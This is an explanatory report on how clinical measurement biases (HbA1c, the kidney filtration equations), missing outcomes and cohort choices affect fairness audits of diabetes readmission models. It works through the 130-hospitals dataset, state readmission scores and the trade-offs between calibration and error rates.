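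The case for concern is stronger for *G6PD*. Breeyear, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive selection at G6PD and disparities in diabetes complications*, found that carriers of a *G6PD* variant had more diabetic eye disease than other people with the same HbA1c. The researchers attribute 12% of the eye disease among people of African ancestry with diabetes to the variant. Doctors who rely on HbA1c may think a carrier's blood sugar is under control and delay stronger treatment.

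A fixed correction for Black patients would therefore help some and harm others. Subtracting 0.4 points would make many readings reflect average glucose more accurately. But a male carrier's reading is already about 0.4 points lower than a White patient's at the same glucose, because one effect raises it by 0.4 and the other lowers it by 0.8. The correction would double that error. Measuring glucose directly avoids the problem.

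If HbA1c is the label, the test can show a difference between groups whose blood sugar is the same. In an invented example, HbA1c in group A is normally distributed with a mean of 7.5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so about 16% of the group is above 9%, a common marker of poor control. Group B has the same glucose, but its HbA1c readings are 0.4 points higher, so about 23% of it is above 9%. A model that predicts "HbA1c above 9%" could be perfectly calibrated in both groups and still send more of group B to a program for high blood sugar.

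When a model uses HbA1c as an input, the effect depends on the outcome it predicts. If the outcome is eye disease, and the disease depends only on glucose, the model will tend to overestimate risk for group B and underestimate it for *G6PD* carriers. If the auditor records both kinds of patient as "Black", these errors partly cancel out, and the model can look well calibrated for Black patients overall while the carriers go without help.

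### The change in the kidney equation

Laboratories usually estimate the kidneys' filtration rate by putting a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, into an equation. Until 2021, the main equations also used race. A common 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for patients recorded as Black, because Black participants in the studies behind it had higher creatinine at the same measured filtration rate. Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor guide to a person's body, and that the higher estimates could delay treatment or referral for a transplant. In September 2021, a task force of two national kidney organizations recommended a new equation without race.

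The table shows the results of the 2009 and 2021 equations for a 60-year-old man. A rate below 60 for at least three months counts as chronic kidney disease.

| Creatinine, mg/dL | Recorded group | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Black | 69 | 63 |
| 1.3 | White | 59 | 63 |
| 1.4 | Black | 63 | 58 |
| 1.4 | White | 54 | 58 |

Under the new equation, the White patient with a creatinine of 1.3 no longer has chronic kidney disease by this measure, and the Black patient with a creatinine of 1.4 now does, although neither patient's kidneys have changed. Errors in recorded ethnicity also affected the old equation's estimates, so a Black patient whom a clerk had recorded as White received the lower one.

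Diao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *National Projections for Clinical Implications of Race-Free Creatinine-Based GFR Estimating Equations*, estimated that if race-free equations were used nationwide, about 434,000 more Black adults would meet the definition of chronic kidney disease and about 5.5 million adults of other groups would no longer meet it.

The new equation's errors still differ between groups. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) developed it in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* and compared estimates from it and the 2009 equation with directly measured filtration. The 2009 equation's typical estimate was 3.7 units too high for Black participants and 0.5 too high for others. The 2021 equation's was 3.6 too low for Black participants and 3.9 too high for others. The errors are now similar in size but opposite in direction, so a Black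 person and a non-Black person with the same measured filtration can get estimates about 7.5 units apart. Adding cystatin C, a protein whose blood level depends less on muscle, makes the estimates more accurate and narrows this difference.

A model trained on records from before 2021 will therefore receive different inputs today. If it uses filtration rate to predict readmission, its scores will rise for many Black patients and fall for many White patients with no change in their health. If chronic kidney disease is the label, the base rates change too, and an analyst auditing data that span 2021 may mistake the effect of the new equation for a change in disease. The analyst can recalculate filtration rate from stored creatinine, age and sex, but can't tell which diagnoses doctors would have entered if they had seen the new numbers. Urine albumin tests don't use the equation, so their results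 are more comparable over time.

### Outcomes that never reach the record

Some complications are recorded only after a test. Luk and colleagues cite two Chinese studies of diabetic eye disease. In one, staff photographed every patient's retina and found 79.6 new cases per 1,000 person-years. The other used diagnosis codes and found 2.9. The photographed patients came from a hospital and may have been sicker, but that can hardly explain a 27-fold difference.

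If two groups are tested at different rates, their recorded disease rates will differ even when the true rates are the same. Black adults with diagnosed diabetes are slightly more likely to have a yearly eye examination than all adults with diagnosed diabetes (71.8% and 66.0%). Suppose 20% of both populations have eye disease and doctors can record it only in patients they examine. The recorded rates would be 14.4% and 13.2%, a relative difference of 9% due entirely to testing. A model trained on such a label predicts testing as well as illness. Health care costs, which some programs use as a label for need, have a related weakness because patients who can't get care cost less.

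Diabetes can go unrecorded when people miss appointments. CDC takes its diabetes figures for most groups from surveys, but for American Indian and Alaska Native adults it uses Indian Health Service records. In those records, a patient counts as having diabetes only after at least two visits with a diabetes code in one year. Recorded prevalence fell in fiscal year 2020, which CDC attributes to disrupted care during the COVID-19 pandemic.

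A health system that uses only its own records will count patients who are readmitted elsewhere as not readmitted. The share of readmissions it misses may differ between groups if, for example, one group lives farther away or changes insurance more often.

In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 hospital stays. Group A has 100 readmissions and group B has 120. The health system's records miss 10% of group A's readmissions and 20% of group B's.

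| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readmission rate | 10.0% | 12.0% | 2.0 points | 1.20 |
| Recorded readmission rate | 9.0% | 9.6% | 0.6 points | 1.07 |

If the true readmission rates are 10% in group A and 12% in group B, and the records miss 10% of group A's readmissions and 20% of group B's, the recorded gap shrinks by more than two-thirds, from 2 points to 0.6. The recorded ratio of group B's rate to group A's equals the true ratio multiplied by 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 0.89, so group B would appear to have the lower rate if its true rate were less than 12.5% above group A's. If the records instead missed 20% of group A's readmissions and 10% of group B's, the recorded rates would be 8.0% and 10.8%, and the gap would grow to 2.8 points.

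A model trained on these records could predict a readmission rate of 9.0% for group A and 9.6% for group B. Its observed-to-expected ratio would be 1 in both groups if only recorded readmissions were counted. If every readmission were counted, the ratio would be 1.11 for group A and 1.25 for group B, so the model would underestimate risk in both groups, especially in group B.

Unrecorded readmissions can also distort error rates. Suppose the model flags half of the recorded readmissions in each group, 45 of 90 and 48 of 96, so both false negative rates appear to be 50%. Patients who go to other hospitals often have few earlier stays in this system's records, which makes them look low-risk. If the model missed 8 of group A's 10 unrecorded readmissions and 20 of group B's 24, the true false negative rates would be 53% and 57%.

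Retraining the model on the same records won't fix these errors, because the same readmissions will still be missing. Insurance claims or statewide hospital records can recover many of them. If a health system can link only some of its patients to such data, it can use those patients to estimate the share of readmissions it misses in each group, provided they resemble the rest.

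## Fairness audits built on the 130-hospitals dataset

Hospitals rarely publish patient records, so researchers who want to try out a fairness audit often use the public 130-hospitals dataset, which describes 101,766 hospital stays by patients with diabetes between 1999 and 2008. Several teams have used it to compare a readmission model's results across ethnic groups. Their findings range from a large bias to none, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in which stays they kept and how they measured fairness.

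### How the dataset was made

Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014) created the dataset for *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, which examines whether patients with diabetes are readmitted less often if hospital staff measure their HbA1c. They were not studying ethnicity. Their data came from Health Facts, a database of records from hospitals that use the Cerner system. Hospitals joined voluntarily, so they are not a random sample of US hospitals.

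The researchers kept inpatient admissions that included a diagnosis of any kind of diabetes, lasted 1 to 14 days, and involved at least one laboratory test and at least one medication. About 500,000 of the 5 million admissions in the database had a recorded diabetes diagnosis, and 101,766 met all the conditions.

It isn't clear how many hospitals these stays came from. The paper's counts by hospital size add up to 130, but its counts by region add up to 120, and its discussion mentions 54 hospitals.

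The readmission field has three values: a return within 30 days, a later return, and no recorded return. Strack and colleagues filled it in by looking for each patient's next inpatient stay in the database. A patient who went to a hospital outside the original network therefore counts as not readmitted. Unlike Medicare's measure, the field also doesn't separate planned from unplanned returns.

tidymodels' *Fair prediction of hospital readmission*, a tutorial for a family of packages in the R programming language, gives counts for every recorded ethnic group. Its version has 71,515 stays, three fewer than the number of patients in the full dataset, so it almost certainly has one stay per patient. The readmission rates below are averages over ten random parts of the data.

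| Recorded group | Patients | Share | Readmitted within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 53,491 | 74.8% | 9.0% |
| Black | 12,887 | 18.0% | 8.5% |
| Hispanic | 1,517 | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Asian | 497 | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Other | 1,177 | 1.6% | 6.8% |
| Unknown | 1,946 | 2.7% | 7.2% |

In the 130-hospitals dataset, Black patients have a slightly lower readmission rate than White patients, whereas in the 2019 study of insured adults they had a higher one. Strack and colleagues found rates of 8.8% for Black patients and 9.5% for White patients in the cohort they analyzed. The gap of 0.6 percentage points is barely larger than chance would explain, and it disappeared after they adjusted for age, diagnosis and other factors. Readmissions to other hospitals are missing from the dataset and could have hidden a higher true rate among Black patients, but this can't be checked with the data available.

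Strack and colleagues merged Hispanic, Asian and other patients into one group. Among patients who went home, this group had 23% lower adjusted odds of readmission than Black patients. Among those discharged elsewhere, such as to a nursing facility, it had 28% higher odds. The published results don't show which of the merged groups produced this pattern.

### From research file to benchmark

After the study, the team gave the data to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public library of datasets. Fairlearn, an open-source project that develops fairness tools for Python, prepared its own version for a tutorial at the 2021 SciPy conference. At a community call in March 2022, Fairlearn contributors agreed to propose adding this version to the project's built-in datasets. Users can now load it with a single command.

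The simplified version makes some checks impossible. According to Fairlearn's *Diabetes 130-Hospitals Dataset*, it has all 101,766 stays but only 25 columns, and omits the patient number. Without that number, a user can't select each patient's first stay or make sure that the same patient doesn't appear in both the training and test data. The discharge column distinguishes only "home" from "other", so a user can't remove patients who died. Diseases of the heart and circulation, the most common main diagnosis in Strack and colleagues' cohort, have no category of their own.

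Fairlearn's default label is readmission within 30 days, but users can also choose readmission at any time, which raises the share of positives from 11% to 46%. An audit of the second label measures something different, because a readmission eight months after discharge is little evidence of whether the patient needed a phone call in the first week.

Papers published in 2026 still use the dataset. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (Patro, Subhadarsani and Badam, 2026) calls it a "de-facto benchmark" and adds computer-generated clinical notes to it, in a mixture of Hindi and English, to see whether text improves prediction. The paper discusses health equity, but its table of patient characteristics leaves out ethnicity. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (Nakatani and Hashimoto, 2026) uses the data to illustrate a way of comparing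 models. *Towards Extended Reality Intelligence for Monitoring and Predicting Patient Readmission Risks* (Sanchez, Tran and Chheang, 2026) uses it for a prototype that displays a patient's risk in a doctor's headset.

The most thorough fairness audit is in a supplement to *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a new audit method.

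### How cohort rules change the base rate

These papers all start from the same file and count returns within 30 days, yet their base rates range from about 5% to 11.4%.

| Source | Stays kept | Cohort rule | Readmitted within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patro and colleagues | 101,766 | All stays | 11.2% |
| Modenesi and colleagues | 99,343 | No deaths or discharges to hospice | 11.4% |
| Strack and colleagues | 69,984 | First stay per patient, no deaths or hospice | 9.2% |
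| Nakatani and Hashimoto | 69,973 | First stay per patient, no deaths or hospice | 9.0% |
| tidymodels | 71,515 | Apparently one stay per patient | 8.8% |
| Sanchez and colleagues | About 100,000 | None stated | About 5% |

Removing stays that ended in death or discharge to hospice raises the readmission rate slightly, because patients who die in hospital can't return and those in hospice rarely do. Modenesi and colleagues removed 2,423 such stays.

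Keeping only the first stay has a larger effect. The cohorts of Modenesi and colleagues and of Nakatani and Hashimoto differ by about 29,400 stays, nearly all of them second or later stays by the same patients. About 5,000 of those stays, or roughly 17%, were followed by a readmission, compared with 9% of first stays. The first-stay rule therefore removes many of the stays that are most important for a readmission program to identify.

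Nakatani and Hashimoto report that, even with matching rules, they could not exactly reproduce the original counts from the current public file. Their cohort has 11 fewer patients and 182 fewer readmissions than the original.

No stated rule explains the figure of about 5%, but the results of Sanchez and colleagues fit it, so it isn't just a misprint. Their model found 59% of the readmissions in the test data, 9% of its flags were correct, and its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of readmissions it found and the share of other patients it correctly left unflagged) was about 65%. These three figures fit together only if about 5% of the test stays were positive. If the researchers kept roughly 100,000 stays, more than half of the early readmissions were missing from the data before they trained the model.

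The rules for selecting a cohort can also change an ethnic comparison. In an invented example, 9% of first stays and 17% of later stays lead to a readmission in both ethnic groups. Later stays make up 25% of group A's stays and 35% of group B's. With all stays included, the readmission rates are 11.0% for group A and 11.8% for group B. If the analyst keeps only first stays, both rates are 9%. In the 2019 study, Black patients' stays were more likely than White patients' stays to follow another admission within a year, so the same effect could occur in practice.

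Strack and colleagues reasonably kept one stay per patient, since their statistical model assumed independent observations. But a hospital that uses a readmission model will score every discharge, including those from repeat stays. An audit of such a model should keep repeat stays and put all of a patient's stays in either the training or the test data, as Patro and colleagues and Modenesi and colleagues did. If a patient's stays are split between the two, the model may seem to predict well partly because it was trained on the same patients.

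The cohort may also affect how accurate a model looks. A common measure of accuracy is concordance (also called AUC), which is how often a readmitted patient has a higher score than one who was not readmitted. Guessing would give 0.5. Concordance was 0.60 to 0.62 in the one-stay-per-patient cohorts of tidymodels and of Nakatani and Hashimoto, and 0.64 to 0.66 in the cohorts with repeat stays used by Patro and colleagues and by Modenesi and colleagues. The models differ too, but the cohorts could contribute to the gap because earlier admissions are among the strongest predictors, and patients on their first recorded stay have fewer of them. Even the higher values are modest, so every model tested on these data will miss many readmissions or flag many patients who are not readmitted.

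### A single ratio for race, sex and age

Raza (2022), in *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting, Diagnosing, and Mitigating Health Disparities*, reports a large bias in a readmission model and a method that removes it. The measure is the disparate impact ratio:

Disparate impact ratio = share of the disadvantaged group marked positive ÷ share of the advantaged group marked positive

If a model flags 15% of one group and 20% of the other, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. Raza treats ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 as acceptable, a convention based on the four-fifths rule in US employment law. The original model, a logistic regression, had a ratio of 0.750. After correction, the ratio was 1.012 and accuracy had fallen from 84.3% to 80.2%.

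The correction, called reweighting, gives some patients more influence on the model during training. Each combination of group and outcome gets a weight:

Weight = (share of patients in the group × share of patients with the outcome) ÷ share of patients with both

Reweighting should hardly affect the model for Black and White patients, because the weights calculated from Strack and colleagues' counts are close to 1. In their cohort, 1,116 of 12,626 Black patients and 4,943 of 52,300 White patients were readmitted, or 9.3% of the two groups combined. If readmission were unrelated to ethnicity, about 1,178 Black patients would have been readmitted. Each readmitted Black patient gets a weight of 1,178 ÷ 1,116, or 1.06, and each readmitted White patient gets 0.99.

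The ratio of the two readmission rates is 0.94, well within Raza's acceptable range, so the gap in recorded readmissions is too small to explain the reported ratio of 0.750 on its own. The model may have exaggerated a small difference at its cutoff, or the bias may concern sex or age instead. Raza treats Black patients, women, and people outside the main working ages as disadvantaged, but reports one ratio for all three characteristics, so readers can't tell which group the model flagged less often.

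The ethnic comparison is also unclear. Raza's text compares Black with "non-Black" patients, while the table describing the experiment compares White with non-White patients. Hispanic and Asian patients belong to the advantaged group in the first comparison and the disadvantaged group in the second. In the tidymodels counts, 91% of "non-Black" patients are White, so a model could fail Hispanic or Asian patients badly without much effect on the non-Black average.

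The accuracy figures are also hard to believe. Raza describes them as balanced accuracy, but a balanced accuracy of 84.3% would normally require a concordance of about 0.84 or higher, and the other papers on these data report 0.60 to 0.72. If the figure is ordinary accuracy, the model did worse than predicting that no patient would be readmitted, which would be correct for 89% of all stays.

Raza also misinterprets the result of another correction method. It produced a ratio of 0.132, which means the model marked the disadvantaged group positive far less often, but Raza describes the ratio as above 1.25 and favorable to that group.

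A ratio of 1 would not necessarily be fair, because it doesn't account for who is actually readmitted. In the 2019 study, the readmission rates were 12.2% for Black patients and 10.2% for White patients, so a model that flagged every patient who was readmitted and no one else would have a ratio of 1.2. Lowering that ratio to 1 would mean withholding help from some Black patients who need it or giving it to some White patients who don't.

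### An audit without the patients who never returned

Al-Zanbouri, Sharma and Raza (2024), in *Equity in Healthcare*, give results for each ethnic group, which makes their audit much easier to check. They compared naive Bayes, a generalized linear model, a neural network and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They conclude that gradient boosting was the most accurate and the most equitable.

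Before training, the researchers dropped all 54,864 stays with no recorded readmission, along with stays that lacked ethnicity or a diagnosis. Each of the remaining 45,715 stays was followed by a readmission, so the models learned to separate early readmissions from late ones. A hospital can't use such a model as intended, because at discharge nobody knows which patients will eventually be readmitted.

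A false positive in this audit is therefore a patient who returned after more than 30 days. The audit does not measure false flags among patients who never returned, who account for more than half of all stays.

Dropping patients who never returned can create an ethnic gap in early readmission that wasn't there before. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 stays, and 100 in each group lead to a return within 30 days, so both have an early readmission rate of 10%. Another 300 stays in group A and 500 in group B lead to a later return. Once the patients who never returned are dropped, the rate is 25% in group A (100 of 400) and 17% in group B (100 of 600).

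After this exclusion, about 24% of the remaining stays should be positive. The paper's class ratio, printed as "1:3:13" but apparently meant to be 1 to 3.13, gives the same share. The published error rates imply something else. They include the false discovery rate, the share of flagged patients who turn out not to have the outcome. An auditor can combine it with the share flagged and the false negative rate to recover the base rate:

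Base rate = share flagged × (1 − false discovery rate) ÷ (1 − false negative rate)

The formula gives the base rate by dividing the share of all patients whom the model flagged correctly by the share of actual positives that it found. For example, gradient boosting flagged 36% of White patients, or 360 of every 1,000. Of those flags, 7% were wrong, so about 335 were right. The model missed 32% of positives, so those 335 are 68% of all positives. That implies about 492 positives per 1,000 patients, a base rate of 49%.

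| Recorded group | Share flagged | False discovery rate | False negative rate | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 36% | 7% | 32% | 49% |
| Black | 37% | 8% | 30% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 39% | 4% | 32% | 55% |
| Asian | 58% | 0% | 12% | 66% |
| Other | 50% | 8% | 27% | 63% |

The implied base rate for White patients is twice the 24% in the researchers' cohort and more than four times the 11% in the full dataset. Rounding can't explain the gap, because the unrounded figures would still give 48% to 51%. The other published rates also fit a base rate of about half. With 492 positives among 1,000 White patients, the false positive rate would be 25 of 508, or 5%, and overall accuracy would be about 82%, both of which match the values the paper reports.

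The most likely explanation is that the researchers balanced the data, for instance by adding copies of positive cases or artificial ones, and then tested the models on the balanced version. Developers often balance training data so that a rare outcome has more influence on the model, but the test data need to keep the real base rate, because otherwise the false discovery rate has no practical meaning. The paper does not describe any balancing, so this is a guess.

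The results by age support it. For gradient boosting, the same formula implies a base rate of 26% for patients under 40, 69% for those aged 60 to 79, and 40% for those aged 80 to 99. Real readmission rates vary much less. Strack and colleagues found 7.4% for patients aged 30 to 60 and 10.2% for older patients. Artificial cases made by averaging real patients could cluster at the most common ages and produce the peak at 60 to 79.

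The base rate strongly affects how useful the model appears. Suppose it kept its 68% detection rate and 5% false positive rate among all patients at discharge, where 11% return early. Of 1,000 patients, it would correctly flag 75 and wrongly flag about 45, so 37% of its flags would be wrong instead of 7%. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the model's data included no patients who don't return.

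Some of the paper's results contradict each other. Its table of overall performance gives gradient boosting a recall of 99.8%, which means it missed 0.2% of positives. But the table by ethnic group shows that it missed 12% to 32% of positives, depending on the group, and an overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every group. The abstract also gives a false discovery rate of 7% for Asian patients, but that figure doesn't appear for them under any of the four models.

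Three of the four models had a false positive rate of zero for Asian patients. These patients make up about 1% of the data, so a test set containing a fifth of the stays would include about 90 of them. Only about 30 of those would be negatives at the implied base rate. A model with an underlying false positive rate of 5% would still produce no false positives among 30 negatives about one time in five. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that the models work better for Asian patients.

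In their summary, Al-Zanbouri and colleagues choose the best model for each group by the share of patients it flagged. By that standard, gradient boosting is best for Asian patients because it flagged 58% of them, and a model that flagged every patient would rank even higher. They also discuss the results as if the models diagnosed diabetes, although every patient in the dataset already has it.

In all four models, the false negative rates for Black and White patients are within two percentage points of each other. If balancing affected both groups alike, the models separated early from late readmissions about equally well in both.

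### Perfect scores from a model that flags nobody

The tidymodels tutorial is more careful about small groups. To show how much their rates vary by chance, it splits the data into ten random parts and calculates the readmission rate in each. The rate for Asian patients had a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points across the parts, compared with 0.4 for White patients. The tutorial therefore merges everyone not recorded as Black or White into one group of 5,137 and notes that this loses detail.

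The tutorial then compares logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks on three fairness measures, each of which is 0 when there is no gap between groups. The first compares the share of readmitted patients that a model correctly flags in each group. The second also compares false positive rates, and the third compares the share of all patients flagged. The tutorial selects a boosted-tree model that combines good concordance with a small gap on the second measure.

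On the test data, the chosen model scored exactly 0 on all three. Three groups of real patients would almost never have identical error rates, so an exact zero suggests that the model flagged nobody. Its accuracy of 91.2% is what always predicting "no readmission" would achieve, as the tutorial points out. This could happen because the software, by default, flags a patient only if the predicted risk is above 50%, and with a base rate of 8.8% and weak predictors, few or no patients score that high.

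If that is right, the false negative rate is 100% in every group. Because the model is equally useless for every group, it gets a perfect score on all three measures. The tutorial reports that its best-performing models also tended to be the fairest, but that pattern may partly come from models that flag almost nobody.

The scores may still be useful, since the model's concordance was 0.60. If a hospital has enough staff to call 10% of patients, an auditor could flag the 10% with the highest scores and compare false negative rates at that cutoff. The tutorial also recommends checking how many readmitted patients the model flags, which would have exposed the problem immediately.

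### The Black-White calibration check

Modenesi and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They kept repeat stays, removed deaths and hospice discharges, and kept all of each patient's stays in the same part of the data. They trained a boosted-tree model on 43 variables known at discharge, adjusted its probabilities using separate patients, and tested it on 29,782 stays by another 20,997 patients. They finalized their methods before looking at the outcomes in the test data.

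The model overestimated risk by 0.3 percentage points for Black patients and 0.5 points for White patients. The estimated gap between these errors was −0.1 points, with an interval of −1.8 to 1.5 points. This is the best evidence from the dataset that a readmission model can be about equally well calibrated for both groups.

The interval doesn't rule out a gap large enough to matter. In the 2019 study, a model based on White patients underestimated Black patients' readmission rate by about 1.1 points, and the interval includes a gap of that size. It is wide partly because it allows for many comparisons at once. Based on the two groups' separate intervals, an interval for this comparison alone would run from roughly −1.0 to 0.8 points, so a gap of 1.1 points is unlikely but still possible.

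The researchers also looked for gaps among similar patients, whom they sorted into 37 sets by the features that predict readmission. Only 20 sets had enough data to compare Black and White patients, and none showed a clear gap. But the estimates were imprecise. Only 9% of Black patients' stays were in sets where the researchers could rule out an average gap of more than 5 percentage points, which would be very large given the base rate of 11.4%. For a gap of more than 10 points, the share was 42%.

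Good calibration is also easier to achieve in this test than in practice. Modenesi and colleagues trained, adjusted and tested the model on patients from the same hospitals and years, and Black patients were a large group throughout. A hospital that buys a model usually gets one trained on other hospitals' patients. The calibration check also can't detect readmissions to hospitals outside the network, even if these were more common among Black patients.

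### What the dataset can and can't test

The dataset is large enough to compare calibration or error rates between Black and White patients, provided the auditor keeps all stays, splits the data by patient and reports the cutoff. It is also useful for teaching and for testing whether an audit method can find an error that a researcher added on purpose.

The 130-hospitals dataset has too few patients for most ethnic comparisons. About 41 of the 497 Asian patients in the tidymodels version were readmitted. A test set with a quarter of the data would include about 10 of those readmitted patients, so each additional one the model missed would raise the false negative rate by about 10 percentage points. Hispanic patients had about 122 readmissions, or about 30 in such a test set. American Indian, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander patients have no category of their own, so an auditor can't study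 them.

Auditors also cannot tell from the data whether hospitals contribute to an ethnic gap, because the public file has no hospital identifiers. Readmission rates differ widely between hospitals, so if most of the Black patients came from a few hospitals, a Black-White comparison would partly compare those hospitals with the rest. Modenesi and colleagues could allow for similarities between stays by the same patient but, without hospital identifiers, not between patients at the same hospital, so their margins of error may be too small.

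The dataset is a poor test of models that predict diabetes complications. Its only outcome after discharge is readmission. Each stay has at most three coded diagnoses, so the record of a patient with heart failure, pneumonia and diabetes might omit kidney disease. Staff measured HbA1c during only 18.4% of the stays that Strack and colleagues analyzed. The file also has no kidney filtration rates or urine albumin results, so an auditor can't use it to study how the 2021 kidney equation changes a model's scores.

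The records also describe care that has since changed. The newest are from 2008, four years before Medicare began to penalize hospitals for readmissions. The drug list includes troglitazone, which left the US market in 2000, but no SGLT2 inhibitors or GLP-1 drugs. Sanchez and colleagues argue that their results show risk patterns that are stable over time, but they can't show that because they both trained and tested their model on this old dataset. The file has no admission dates, so an analyst can't train a model on the early years and test it on the later ones. A hospital that wants to know whether its current model is fair needs to test it on its own recent patients.

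## Audits of risk scores used by hospitals and health plans

Many hospitals use risk scores that someone else developed. In 2017, for example, Duke Health adopted a readmission score from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, according to *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2026). Two large audits of widely used scores seem to conflict. In one, readmission scores missed a larger share of White patients' readmissions than of Black patients'. In the other, a score that selects patients for extra care ranked Black patients below White patients who were less sick. The difference comes partly from what error rates measure and partly from the label each score was tested against.

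### Readmission scores in Maryland and Florida

Wang and colleagues' 2024 study used state records from 2016 to 2019, covering 1.9 million adult hospital stays in Maryland and 8.7 million in Florida. The records link each patient's stays at different hospitals in the same state. The study covers all conditions and has no separate results for diabetes.

The researchers tested three models:

- **LACE** gives points for length of stay, emergency admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. A patient with 10 or more points counts as high-risk.
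- **HOSPITAL** is a similar points score. It normally includes two blood tests, hemoglobin and sodium, which the state records lack, so the researchers left them out and adjusted the scoring.
- **The CMS model** uses age and more than 100 other variables, mostly diagnoses. Medicare uses it mainly to compare hospitals. The researchers tested it on general medical patients, first with its published coefficients and then after retraining it on half of those patients' stays.

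In Maryland, 11.13% of White patients' stays and 12.77% of Black patients' stays led to an unplanned readmission. In Florida, the rates were 13.94% and 17.14%.

| Model | State | False negative rate, White | False negative rate, Black | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | Maryland | 72% | 63% | 11% | 16% |
| LACE | Florida | 71% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
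| HOSPITAL | Maryland | 75% | 69% | 10% | 12% |
| HOSPITAL | Florida | 71% | 59% | 12% | 14% |
| CMS, as published | Maryland | 34% | 24% | 43% | 54% |
| CMS, as published | Florida | 47% | 28% | 34% | 47% |
| CMS, retrained | Maryland | 31% | 26% | 31% | 35% |
| CMS, retrained | Florida | 41% | 28% | 30% | 38% |

In every row, the false negative rate is higher for White patients and the false positive rate is higher for Black patients. Patients from low-income ZIP codes also had lower false negative rates and higher false positive rates than other patients.

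The retrained CMS model seems to miss far fewer readmissions than LACE in large part because its cutoff flags more patients. If about 11% of the Maryland patients it scored were readmitted, it flagged roughly 36% of all the patients it scored, while LACE flagged 14%. The retrained model also ranked patients somewhat better, with a concordance of 0.74 compared with 0.68 for LACE.

In the table, more of White patients' readmissions go unflagged, which suggests that the scores put them at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt this, because the rates may also reflect gaps in care and how patients use hospitals, though their study didn't test that explanation. Even an unbiased score would produce the same pattern if one group had a higher readmission rate.

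### Why a calibrated score has unequal error rates

In this invented example, a score gives every patient a readmission risk of either 20% or 8%, and the hospital flags everyone at 20%. The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Flagged, with a 20% risk | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged and readmitted | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged, with an 8% risk | 1,000 | 800 |
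| Not flagged but readmitted | 80 | 64 |
| Base rate | 10% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 160 of 1,080, or 15% | 320 of 1,056, or 30% |
| False negative rate | 80 of 120, or 67% | 64 of 144, or 44% |

The base rates differ by only 2 percentage points, yet the false positive rates differ by 15 points and the false negative rates by 22. More of group B's patients are at the 20% level, so more of them are above the cutoff, whether or not they are later readmitted.

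The hospital could equalize the false negative rates by also flagging a third of group A's patients at the 8% level. Group A's false negative rate would fall to 44%, but its false positive rate would rise to 43%, compared with 30% for group B. Some group A patients with an 8% risk would also get a call when group B patients with the same risk would not.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is general. They were responding to a dispute over a risk tool used in criminal courts. Critics had shown that the tool's errors fell differently on Black and White defendants, and its defenders had replied that its estimates were equally well calibrated for both. Kleinberg and colleagues considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average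 score in each group, and people who don't have the outcome also get the same average score in each group. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

A short argument shows why. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of patients who are readmitted, and *y* the average score of those who are not. In a calibrated group, the average score of all patients equals the base rate:

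*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*

Rearranging gives *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If two groups have the same *x* and *y* but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score nearly meeting all three conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions. The result applies to risk estimates made by doctors as well as by software.

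In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a related result for yes-or-no flags:

False positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (share of flags that are wrong ÷ share that are right) × (1 − false negative rate)

In the example, 80% of flags are wrong in both groups. The formula gives a false positive rate of 0.111 × 4 × 0.333, or 15%, for group A and 0.136 × 4 × 0.556, or 30%, for group B. If flags are equally reliable in two groups with different base rates, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

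### What a flag meant in each state

The published rates for LACE and HOSPITAL are enough to calculate how often flagged and unflagged patients were readmitted. The same calculation isn't possible for the CMS model because the study doesn't give the readmission rate among the patients that model scored.

| Score | State | Flagged patients readmitted, White | Flagged patients readmitted, Black | Unflagged patients readmitted, White | Unflagged patients readmitted, Black |
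|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | Maryland | 24% | 25% | 9% | 10% |
| LACE | Florida | 27% | 32% | 12% | 13% |
| HOSPITAL | Maryland | 24% | 28% | 9% | 10% |
| HOSPITAL | Florida | 29% | 38% | 12% | 12% |

In Maryland, LACE flags were nearly equally reliable for Black and White patients. A score with equally reliable flags would produce roughly the same gap in false negative rates as LACE did, about 10 points, so the gap is poor evidence of bias against White patients.

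The HOSPITAL score in Florida is more worrying because flagged Black patients were readmitted much more often than flagged White patients. A hospital that treated all flags alike would underestimate the Black patients' risk. The false negative rates suggest the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues rated this score the least racially biased in Florida on three of their four measures, none of which compares readmission rates among flagged patients. Some of the difference in readmission rates may arise because flagged Black patients had higher scores on average. To check this, an auditor would need to compare Black and White patients with the same score, not just those who were flagged.

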